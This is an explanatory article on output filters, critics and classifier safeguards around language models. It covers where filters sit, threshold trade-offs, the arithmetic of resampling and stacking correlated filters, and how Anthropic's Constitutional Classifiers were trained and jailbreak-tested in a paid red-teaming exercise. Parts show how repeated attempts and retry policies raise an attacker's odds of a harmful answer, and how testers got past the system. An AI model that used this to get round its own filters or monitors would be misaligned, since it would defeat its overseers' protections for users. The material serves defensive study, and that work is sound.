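# Output filters and critics on learned generators

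## What are output filters and critics, and where do they sit?

An output filter inspects what an AI system produces and determines whether it may reach the user. A critic identifies what is wrong with an output so that a person or another program can revise, rank or reject it. Both work beside a generator, the trained system that produces the text, code or images. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several filters that run at once beside the company's language model, Claude. Each covers one type of harm, and together they have to process trillions of tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models read and write.

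People also use "filter" for a component that inspects the user's request before any output exists. The same software often checks both requests and outputs.

### Why a trained generator still needs checking

A language model writes one token at a time. From the prompt and whatever it has written so far, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … y_T are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

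P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

The model therefore spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible answers, and two people who send the same prompt can receive different text.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which makes harmful answers less likely. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, treat this training as a reweighting that shrinks the total probability of harmful answers to a given prompt but leaves those answers possible. They call such training "support-preserving", since the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. They assume that current training methods work this way and do not prove it for any particular commercial model. The assumption matters because Wolf (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment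 in Large Language Models*, proved within one theoretical framework that if a model has any finite probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt exists that will bring it out.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an idea of how much policy-breaking output remains in ordinary use. Before the release, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model regenerate the last answer in each, and graded the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would break its policy on harassment, or about 8,600 in a hundred million. The estimate covers the model's output before any filter acts, and OpenAI warns that automatic grading can be imprecise for behaviour this rare.

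Training also doesn't check the individual answers a model gives in use. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of reasoning methods, explains that training lowers the probability of a bad output in advance, but rejecting a specific bad output takes a separate check at the time of use.

### One request, and the places to inspect it

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, but a few may want to hurt someone. A useful safety warning can open with the same words as harmful instructions.

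A filter can check the prompt before the generator writes anything. This takes little compute because the filter reads one short text once, and blocking the request prevents a harmful answer from being generated. But the filter sees only the question, which here is innocent in nearly every case. Some checks do belong at this stage, such as detecting jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. The guard model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) applies its jailbreak label only to prompts and judges answers by the harm they could do.

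A filter that waits for the finished answer has much more information to use. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that the same prompt can lead to a refusal or a harmful answer, which need opposite labels. But chatbots usually stream their answers, so the user reads each word as the model produces it. *PGuard* (2026), by Alibaba's AAIG group, notes that a verdict at the end cannot protect anyone from text already on the screen.

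A filter can also check the answer while it streams. *SentGuard* (2026) runs the filter after each sentence, because running it after every token would take hundreds of checks per answer and often mean judging half a sentence. The filter checks each sentence while the generator writes the next one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. In the cleaning example, if the filter caught a sentence with dangerous instructions, the user would have read everything before that sentence but not the sentence itself.

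Some answers, such as "Yes, those two are fine together", can't be judged without the question. An exchange classifier therefore judges the response together with the conversation that led to it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built one at Anthropic (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) after testers found ways past an earlier system that had judged prompts and answers separately. Their classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then assesses the answer alongside the prompt, a small batch of tokens at a time.

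The remaining place is inside the generator. To compute each token, a language model passes long lists of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. In its simplest form, which Cunningham and colleagues give as their starting point, it is a single weighted sum:

p = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

ψ_t is the activations at token t, W and b are weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the probe's estimate of how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the generator has already computed. *PGuard*, which uses somewhat more elaborate probes, adds between 0.82% and 2.26% to the running time of a model with more than 100 billion parameters.

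Some misuse is visible only across many requests. A user might ask fifty questions that each look ordinary but together amount to an influence campaign. To catch this, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and searches the summaries for patterns across an account. Filters have still more to inspect when the model is an agent, meaning that it runs commands and operates other software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check both the reasoning and the actions of its model Astra for unauthorised steps.

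Operators usually combine several of these, often in a cascade, where a filter that needs little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a cascade in which small, fast classifiers select content for a slower model to reason about and assess.

### What happens when a filter fires

What a filter returns and how the system responds are separate design choices. *PGuard*, for example, returns only risk scores, and the application built around it can report the problem, interrupt the answer or steer it.

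The bluntest response is to block the whole answer and give the user a refusal instead. If the answer is being streamed, the system may have to stop mid-sentence. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, the application then receives the fragment the model had already produced, plus a signal that the answer ended in a refusal. The developer has to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or the refusals will continue.

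Gentler options keep the conversation going. The system can resample, which means drawing another answer from the generator and checking it. Similarly, one of the filters that Dutt and colleagues tested scores candidate answers for risk and selects a low-risk one. If a critic has supplied an objection, the system can ask the generator to revise its answer in response. The system can also change the generator's instructions before it answers. For example, when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add text to the standing instructions that Claude receives with every conversation. The system can also fall back, handing the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

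A filter on an agent often holds back an action rather than text. The monitor on Astra can pause a task, and in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the work continues. OpenAI acknowledges that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Lastly, a filter can flag an answer silently. It lets the answer through and sends a record to a person or another program for later review, which may lead to a warning to the account holder or the loss of the account. Review can also happen quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that for internal use of Astra, the monitoring system pages staff who can shut a workload down.

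A blocked answer and a model's own refusal look much alike to the user, and they are easy to confuse when reading published figures. Anthropic sends a special stop signal when a classifier refuses, but returns a refusal written by the model as ordinary text. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits the gain to new training methods, so the figure is evidence about the generator but very little evidence about the filters around it.

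### Filters and critics

A filter returns a verdict, which for the cleaning question might be a score of 0.93 and a blocked answer. The generator can then only try again or stop. A critic returns a reason, for instance that the third sentence gives quantities that no safety warning needs, so the generator can delete the quantities and keep the warning.

The distinction between filters and critics is a little less clear in real products. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two designs, one of which is a language model that writes out its judgement. It names the category of harm and, when judging an answer, also says whether the answer was a refusal. The refusals described in Anthropic's developer guide include a category such as "cyber" and a one-sentence explanation. A developer can see from these labels which rule applied, but the labels don't locate the fault or suggest a repair,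 so both systems are much closer to filters than to critics.

An inhibitory filter is the purest case: its only power is to stop an output, and it cannot propose or alter one.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most filters are classifiers, functions that assign a score or label to an input. The score is typically an estimated probability that a text is harmful, and the filter acts when the score exceeds a threshold. A single filter may need many thresholds. *PGuard* sets separate thresholds for each category of harm, for prompts and answers, and for conversations with and without images.

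A filter produces a false positive when it blocks or flags a harmless output, and a miss, or false negative, when it lets a harmful one through. The flag rate is the share of all traffic on which the filter acts, rightly or wrongly. The table shows an invented example in which a filter scores 1,000 outputs, 10 of them harmful, at two different thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
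| Harmful, stopped | 8 | 6 |
| Harmful, let through (misses) | 2 | 4 |
| Harmless, stopped (false positives) | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless, let through | 970 | 985 |
| Flag rate | 2.8% | 1.1% |

At the lower threshold, the filter stops 28 outputs, 20 of which are harmless. Those 20 are only about 2% of the 990 harmless outputs, but they outnumber the harmful outputs it stops because harmful outputs are so rare. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lets through 15 more harmless outputs and 2 more harmful ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both takes a better classifier.

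Operators often set a filter's threshold by first deciding how many interruptions they are willing to impose. For their first comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that the filters would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the filters resisted attacks.

An operator can read the flag rate from the logs, but measuring false positives and misses requires someone to establish which outputs were harmful. Publications sometimes conflate the flag rate with the false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, while Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates would match only if nearly everything the system flagged was harmless. Otherwise,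 the flag rate is a rough upper limit on the false positive rate.

People also disagree about which outputs are harmful, whereas the table assumes they agree on the same 10. The Qwen Team gave its filter three labels (safe, controversial and unsafe) and two modes. Strict mode counts controversial cases as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The team tested the filter on public sets of prompts that other groups had labelled, using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful items the filter caught with the share of its flags that were correct. On a set called ToxicChat, the largest version scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another set, Aegis, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The filter was the same throughout, so much of the apparent error here is disagreement between the people who wrote the labels.

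### Where filters came from

The oldest predecessor of the output filter is the word list. Software blocks any text that contains a banned term. This is fast and easy to understand, but it ignores context, so a medical leaflet and an obscene message can be blocked for the same word. Lists are still used where an exact match is enough. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) mentions blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, as one of OpenAI's tools against child abuse material, and Anthropic compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known abuse images.

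Another line of work began in 2014, when Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks. These pair a generator with a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the generator's outputs from real examples, and the generator learns from the discriminator's classifications. The discriminator helps improve the generator during training, whereas a filter operates once the generator is in use. Meanwhile, websites were training moderation classifiers on posts that human moderators had labelled, and filters still use the scores and thresholds that came from those classifiers.

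Guard models, which are language models trained for moderation, arrived with *Llama Guard* (2023). *HaloGuard 2.0* recounts that Llama Guard treated moderation as following instructions, with one model using a list of risk categories to label both prompts and responses. Among its successors, WildGuard also detects refusals, PolyGuard covers 17 languages, and the Qwen Team's models support 119 languages and dialects. The Qwen Team also released a version that scores an answer token by token as it streams, because earlier open guard models could judge only complete responses.

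## What does a filter do to the range of things a generator produces?

A filter removes some of a generator's outputs and adds none, so we can write its effect as an exact formula. The formula shows how a filter that works almost perfectly on ordinary requests can do badly once someone finds a prompt that makes the generator misbehave.

### The filtered distribution

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the generator produces the output y, and let a(y) be the probability that the filter accepts y. Among the outputs that pass, the probability of y is

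q(y) = p(y) × a(y) / Z

Z is the acceptance rate, the share of the generator's outputs that pass. It equals the sum of p(y) × a(y) over every possible output y. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that a hard filter, one where a(y) is always 0 or 1, preserves the relative odds of any two outputs that pass, because it scales their probabilities by the same factor, 1/Z. If a model rates "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" as 100 times likelier than the same sentence about Africa, and both sentences pass, the first is still 100 times likelier after filtering. A hard filter therefore preserves the generator's knowledge, habits and mistakes among the outputs it accepts.

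Filtering cannot add new outputs, because any output with zero probability under the generator still has zero probability after filtering. It raises the probability of every output that passes, including any harmful ones the filter misses.

The usual measure of how far q has moved from p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs drawn from q. With a hard filter, q(y)/p(y) equals 1/Z for every output that passes, so the divergence is −ln Z. A filter that accepts 98% of outputs gives a divergence of 0.02, and one that accepts 6% gives 2.8. Kim and colleagues also prove that no other distribution satisfying the filter is closer to the original generator.

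A soft filter may accept an output on one occasion and reject it on another, as when a language model samples its verdict on a borderline text. Such a filter multiplies the relative odds of two outputs by the ratio of their acceptance probabilities, and the divergence is smaller than −ln Z.

You can't tell from the acceptance rate which outputs a filter removes. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless outputs might block a random selection of them, which users would barely notice. With the same acceptance rate, it might instead block every answer about drug overdoses, if those made up 1% of harmless outputs.

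### Why banning words gives a different result

Discarding finished answers wastes computation, so an operator might prefer to ban certain words while the generator writes. At each step, the software would set the probability of each banned word to zero and rescale the rest. Kim and colleagues show that this also guarantees that the banned words never appear, but it produces a different distribution of answers than discarding finished answers does.

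In an invented example, half of a model's answers open with mosquitoes and half with beaches, and the word "malaria" appears in 90% of the mosquito answers and 10% of the beach answers. A filter that rejects finished answers containing the word keeps 5% of the original total as mosquito answers and 45% as beach answers, so only one in ten delivered answers opens with mosquitoes. If the software instead bans the word at each step of generation, half the answers still open with mosquitoes, and the model has to continue them without using the word.

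Training the generator only on accepted answers doesn't reproduce the filter either, because forbidden outputs stay possible, as they do after refusal training. Kim and colleagues also prove a more general limit, assuming the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says that some problems can't be solved quickly even though a computer can check their solutions quickly. If a generator writes a hard puzzle followed by a guess at its solution, and a filter rejects wrong guesses, everything that passes is a correctly solved puzzle. A generator that produced this distribution directly, one token at a time, would have to give a puzzle some probability only if it had a solution. Anyone could then use those probabilities to quickly tell whether a puzzle had a solution, which the conjecture rules out.

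This worst-case result shows that a generator plus a filter can sometimes do what no generator of the usual kind can do alone. It doesn't show that any particular safety rule is hard to train into a generator. The filtered system also has to discard drafts, and it draws 1/Z of them on average to get one accepted output.

### Blocking and retrying

A filter might catch 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones. The table shows the effect of such a filter on an ordinary prompt, for which 1% of the generator's outputs are harmful, and on an attack prompt, for which 99% are.

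| | Ordinary prompt | Attack prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs before filtering | 1% | 99% |
| Harmful and passes the filter | 0.05% | 4.95% |
| Harmless and passes the filter | 98.01% | 0.99% |
| Acceptance rate, Z | 98.06% | 5.94% |
| Harmful share of what passes | 0.05% | 83.3% |

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a quicker way to calculate the bottom row. The odds that an accepted output is good equal the odds before filtering multiplied by the ratio of the filter's acceptance rate for good outputs to its rate for bad ones. Here the filter accepts 99% of harmless outputs and 5% of harmful ones, a ratio of 19.8. For the ordinary prompt, the odds of a harmless output start at 99 to 1 and rise to about 1,960 to 1. For the attack prompt, they start at 1 to 99, so the same factor raises them to only 1 to 5.

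An attacker's chance of getting a harmful answer depends on what the system does after the filter rejects an output. If the system refuses and stops, about 94% of attempts end in a refusal and about 5% return a harmful answer. If it silently draws again until an output passes, every attempt ends in an answer, and 83% of those answers are harmful. With the same generator and filter, retrying makes a harmful answer about 17 times more likely.

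Users can also retry themselves. Someone who sends the same attack prompt 14 times to the system that blocks and stops has slightly more than a 50% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Blocking therefore protects much better if the operator also limits repeated attempts, for example by reviewing accounts that trigger many refusals.

The calculation assumes that the 95% and 1% rates hold for both prompts. A real attack prompt may also push the generator towards outputs that the filter is bad at recognising, which would make the result worse.

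On ordinary traffic, retrying helps users whose harmless answers the filter wrongly blocked, and the harmful share of what passes stays at 0.05%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured what happens without a second attempt, in a setting where the filter looks for correct answers rather than harmless ones. A software agent fixed 32.5% of a set of programming issues when the system submitted its first attempt unchecked. When a language model screened that attempt, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected correct fixes and the system had nothing to replace them with.

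### The ceiling on resampling

Research on mathematics and code often calls the filter a verifier. It asks whether an answer is correct, but the arithmetic carries over. Iyengar proves that if a system may draw up to N answers to a single problem and submits one that the verifier accepts, then

chance of submitting a correct answer = precision × (1 − (1 − Z)^N)

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. Precision doesn't depend on N, so it sets a ceiling.

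For the attack prompt above, the filter's precision, meaning the share of passing answers that are harmless, is one in six. Increasing the number of tries from 10 to 50 raises the chance that at least one answer passes from 46% to 95%, but five out of six delivered answers are harmful in both cases.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, described this ceiling when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones through repeated attempts. They had models write short programs and used the tests from HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, as the verifier. They then ran a much larger set of tests to find out which accepted programs worked. They call a broken program that passes the first tests a false positive because those tests are meant to identify good outputs, whereas the same error is a miss for a filter meant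 to detect bad ones.

Accepted programs from weaker models were broken more often. For several weak models, accepted programs worked less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, and no number of retries could close that gap. The larger tests may also have missed some bugs, in which case, as Stroebl and colleagues note, the gaps would be bigger than they measured.

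They also assigned a penalty to each broken program. When the penalty was four times the value of a working program, the best limit on retries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation. When the penalty was high enough, the best policy was not to use the model.

Programs accepted on later tries are less likely to be correct, even though precision on any one problem stays constant. This is because problems differ in difficulty, and each rejection is evidence that the problem is hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate the effect with numbers measured for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They count 58% of the problems as easy, and the model gets these right 87% of the time, compared with 13% for the hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the broken ones. A program accepted on the first try is therefore correct 84% of the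 time. If the tests reject the first program, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and a program accepted on the second try is correct only 58% of the time. For a program accepted on the third try, this falls to 42%.

The same reasoning applies to safety filters, where a rejection is evidence that the prompt is an attack. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is the attack prompt from the table and the rest are ordinary. After one rejected draft, the chance that the prompt is the attack is about 5%, and after two it is about 70%. In practice, false positives tend to cluster on particular harmless prompts, so the true figure after two would be lower, but there is still a good case for allowing one retry and then refusing.

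Later work has tested and refined the ceiling. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines "verifier gain" as the verifier's precision minus the generator's unaided accuracy, which is the most that unlimited resampling could add. Across 144 pairings of generator and verifier, with up to ten tries each, verifier gain predicted the measured improvement, and predicted it better at ten tries than at three, as a limit should. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same result for sampling that produces training data. The risk that an accepted answer is wrong depends on the generator's ability and the verifier's error rate, and does not depend directly on the number of samples. But heavy sampling also brings in answers to problems that the generator almost never solves, and these are the most likely to be wrong.

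Dutt and colleagues saw a similar levelling off with safety filters. As they gave the filters more computation, the rate of harmful outputs fell but stopped falling before it reached zero. They identified harm by keywords, so the remaining rate is weak evidence about real harm.

Iyengar found that the ceiling moves when the generator changes. On HumanEval, the tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models do worse, because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. GPT-4o writes so few wrong programs that most of what passes still works. An operator who upgrades the generator can't assume that the filter's old miss rate still holds. For verifiers that return a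 score, retuning the threshold for the new generator removed the effect in Iyengar's data, but a fixed set of tests has no threshold to retune.

One way around the ceiling is to draw a fixed number of answers and submit the one with the highest score. The result then depends on precision among the top-scoring answers, which may be higher than precision among all accepted answers. In Iyengar's comparison, a combined score from many verifiers picked correct answers to 86–93% of a set of mathematics problems, while accept-or-reject judging reached about 81%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same score picked correct answers to only about 43%, less than a single call to one judge. So this method is an improvement only if the verifier is most reliable when it is most confident.

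### Stacking filters

How much a second filter helps depends on how often it misses the same harmful outputs as the first. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful outputs and their errors are independent, their combined miss rate is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same outputs, it stays at 5%.

The effect on false positives depends on how the operator combines the verdicts. The table uses two filters that each miss 5% of harmful outputs and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones.

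| | Block if either filter fires | Block only if both fire |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, independent errors | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Misses, identical errors | 5% | 5% |
| False positives, independent errors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| False positives, identical errors | 1% | 1% |

A cascade belongs in the right-hand column, because the second filter, which takes more compute, runs only on outputs the first has flagged. The second filter therefore reduces false positives, and it can add misses but not remove them. The first filter needs a low threshold so that it lets very few harmful outputs past, even though it will also flag many harmless ones.

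For the attack prompt with unlimited retries, two independent filters in the left-hand column would cut the harmful share of delivered answers from 83% to about 20%, but two filters with identical errors would leave it at 83%.

Real cases lie between these extremes. If two filters each have a miss rate m, and r is the correlation between their misses, then both miss a harmful output with probability

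m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 5%, a correlation of only 0.1 gives 0.7%, nearly three times the figure for independent errors.

Studies of language models as judges have found much higher correlations than that. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

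effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For k = 9 and r = 0.39, the result is about 2.2, and adding more judges of the same sort could not raise it above about 2.6. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, since people disagree about many of these sentence pairs, but Kohli found that annotator disagreement explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

These judges were classifying sentences, and the errors of safety filters may overlap more or less than theirs did. If the correlation of 0.39 held for two filters with 5% miss rates, about 2.1% of harmful outputs would get past both, roughly eight times as many as if the errors were independent.

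Using models from different developers seems to help only partly. Lu and colleagues found that a verifier accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions resembled the generator's, which is a reason to choose a dissimilar verifier. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges, and finds that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed (the random starting point of training) did not remove the shared errors. Filters that read a generator's activations are another attempt to reduce this overlap in errors.

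A majority vote can lower precision, because it amplifies whichever verdict is already most common. Iyengar analysed 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Moving from one judge call to a majority vote of nine calls raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a slightly larger proportional rise than for correct answers. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes were less uniform, the same change cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved the final results.

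### What revision can reach

Resampling always draws from the same distribution. If a good answer has a probability of one in a million, the system will need about a million drafts to find it, however accurate the filter is.

A critic can change the distribution. When it objects to a draft, the system adds the draft and the objection to the generator's input, and the next draft comes from

p(y | prompt, first draft, objection)

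An objection can give a high probability to an answer that was very unlikely in the first draft. Suppose that, for the attack prompt, an objection raises the harmless share of the next draft from 1% to 50%. The same filter then raises the odds of a harmless answer from 1:1 to 19.8:1, and about 5% of what passes is harmful, compared with 83% for first drafts. The 50% is invented, and experiments on self-correction would have to test whether models respond that well to criticism.

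The closest evidence in Kim and colleagues' work concerns instructions rather than criticism. They wanted outputs that the original model rarely produced, such as a story with a gloomy opening and a happy ending. When they told the model about the requirement, more of its drafts passed the filter, but those drafts were less varied than the ones the filter would have accepted from the original model. Revision after criticism carries a similar risk, because it doesn't have to preserve the relative odds of the potato sentences. A generator that rewrites an answer to correct its tone may also change which continent the answer names.

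A system that revises its drafts still needs a filter to check the last one, because revising an answer doesn't determine whether to accept it. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of Chain-of-Verification, in which a model checks individual facts in its answer and then rewrites it. The method returns one improved answer, with no decision to accept or reject it.

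## How is a classifier filter built and tested?

The calculations so far have taken a filter's miss rate and false positive rate as given. Both depend on the rules the developers write, the examples they train on and the threshold they choose, and measuring them takes a lot of work. Building and testing are unusually well documented for Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and Cunningham and colleagues describe its successors.

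The classifiers target universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain. A beginner trying to make such a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many questions and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. The beginner completes each step of a process with probability 0.95 if the AI gives full detail and 0.5 if it gives half the detail. Suppose a jailbreak of the filtered system yields full detail for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest, an assumption based on their most successful tester. The average chance of completing a step is then

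0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The beginner's chance of success over ten steps falls from 60% without the filter to 7% with it. Sharma and colleagues estimate that over fifty steps the filter reduces the chance about 100,000-fold. They offer these numbers only as an illustration, since a real person could notice a mistake and ask again. But if the model is even roughly right, a filter that leaks some harmful answers can still be worth having.

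### Writing the rules and generating examples

Building a classifier filter starts with a list of rules in plain language, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining, producing or dispersing certain restricted chemicals, but allows explanations of common medicines, household products and school chemistry. The list of permitted topics mainly serves to reduce refusals, but removing it also made the system easier to jailbreak. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons work needs a higher threshold to keep refusals tolerable, so it misses more attacks.

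Next, the developers generate examples of both kinds. They use a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, to write questions about each topic in the rules, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals, because a refusal labelled "harmful" would train the classifier to flag refusals. The developers then create more examples by translating the originals, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also give a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and have it invent new ones. Contractors supply a pool of ordinary questions.

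Sharma and colleagues warn that adding low-quality attack examples to the training data can make a classifier worse, so they recommend first checking that each attack works on an unguarded model. The main advantage of the method is speed. When testers find a new weakness, the developers can change the rules and generate a new training set without collecting examples by hand.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a similar process for an open guard model that covers topics from violence to copyright. The Qwen Team assembled more than 1.19 million examples, some written by people and some by models. Models trained to refuse rarely write harmful answers, so the team got those from base models, which haven't had that training. The team also wrote prompts in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as a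 sign of danger. Several Qwen models voted on the labels, and the combined labels had an F1 score above 90 against a set of human labels.

The mix of examples also changes how strict the classifier is. When the Qwen Team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the classifier started passing borderline cases that it had previously flagged. The team used this effect to find cases for its "controversial" label. It trained strict and lenient classifiers on half of the data, ran them on the other half, and applied the label wherever they disagreed.

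### Training a classifier to read a stream

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers used two classifiers, which the developers made by fine-tuning existing language models, or training them further, on the new examples. The input classifier read the whole prompt and predicted a verdict as if it were the next token. The output classifier had an extra layer that produced a score after every token of the answer, so it could stop a harmful answer partway through.

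To train the output classifier, Sharma and colleagues minimise a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For an answer of T tokens with label y (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless), the loss is

λ × L_next + Σ L(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 … T

Here p_t is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, that the complete answer is harmful. L(y, p) is −ln p for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token. Adding it with weight λ helps prevent overfitting to the labels.

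The formula applies the label of the complete answer to every token, including the harmless first words. Cunningham and colleagues describe a problem this causes. If two training answers open with "Many household cleaners contain" and only one later gives dangerous instructions, the classifier is trained on the same opening words with opposite labels. Its loss there is −ln p − ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5, so it learns to give a harmless phrase a 50% chance of being harmful.

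Streaming adds another complication, because the system can't take back a decision to stop. If the score crosses the threshold at token 40, the user never sees token 41, even if the score would have dropped again. Sharma and colleagues therefore wanted to train on the highest score so far instead of the current one. An early false alarm then counts against the classifier for the rest of the text. But this also means that each training step corrects only the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. They solved this by blending the two:

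p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × (highest score up to token t)

where s_t is the current score. The weight ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

### Setting the thresholds

Developers who use two classifiers have to choose two thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting three limits on false positives. On WildChat, the false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points for conversations with several turns, and it could not exceed 5% for single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, it could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

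These limits are much looser than the 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat that Cunningham and colleagues later used. Any comparison of how well two filters catch attacks has to account for such differences.

### What the first version achieved

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the system on attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, including some kinds of jailbreak that weren't in the classifiers' training data.

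Without the classifiers, 86% of the attempts succeeded. With them, fewer than 5% did (4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the work). The developers tested only prompts that had already gotten a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards, so the 86% isn't the success rate of a typical malicious user.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or 19 more refused conversations. Anthropic notes that this increase wasn't statistically significant. It was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, as you'd expect from a filter for chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues later cite 0.38% as the refusal rate itself, but the original paper reports it as an increase.

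The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Most of this came from processing inputs. In a sample of real traffic, the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600, so inputs made up 97% of the text the classifiers processed.

Fine-tuning seems to be worth the effort. Sharma and colleagues also tried prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the filter, with and without worked examples. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any prompted version, while adding fewer refusals and less compute. Larger classifiers and more training data improved the results.

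A filter can also flag a harmful answer too late. To check for this, Sharma and colleagues took about 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts and cut each one off at the token where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts, the text before the cut was already harmful.

### Paying people to break it

Automated tests contain only attacks that the developers have thought of, so Anthropic also uses red-teaming, in which people try to break the system. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours.

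It is hard to tell whether an attack has worked, because an answer can sound dangerous but leave out everything useful. The developers had a helpful-only model answer each question. A language model used those answers to build a rubric listing the key facts that a useful answer would contain, and another model scored each submission against it. An attack on a question counted as successful if its answer scored at least half as high as the helpful-only model's answers did on average.

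None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions at that level. This is good evidence about the prototype, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product. The version with the 0.38-point increase was a different system that these testers never attacked.

Anthropic then put an improved version online for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. According to Anthropic, the system held for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had got past all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one.

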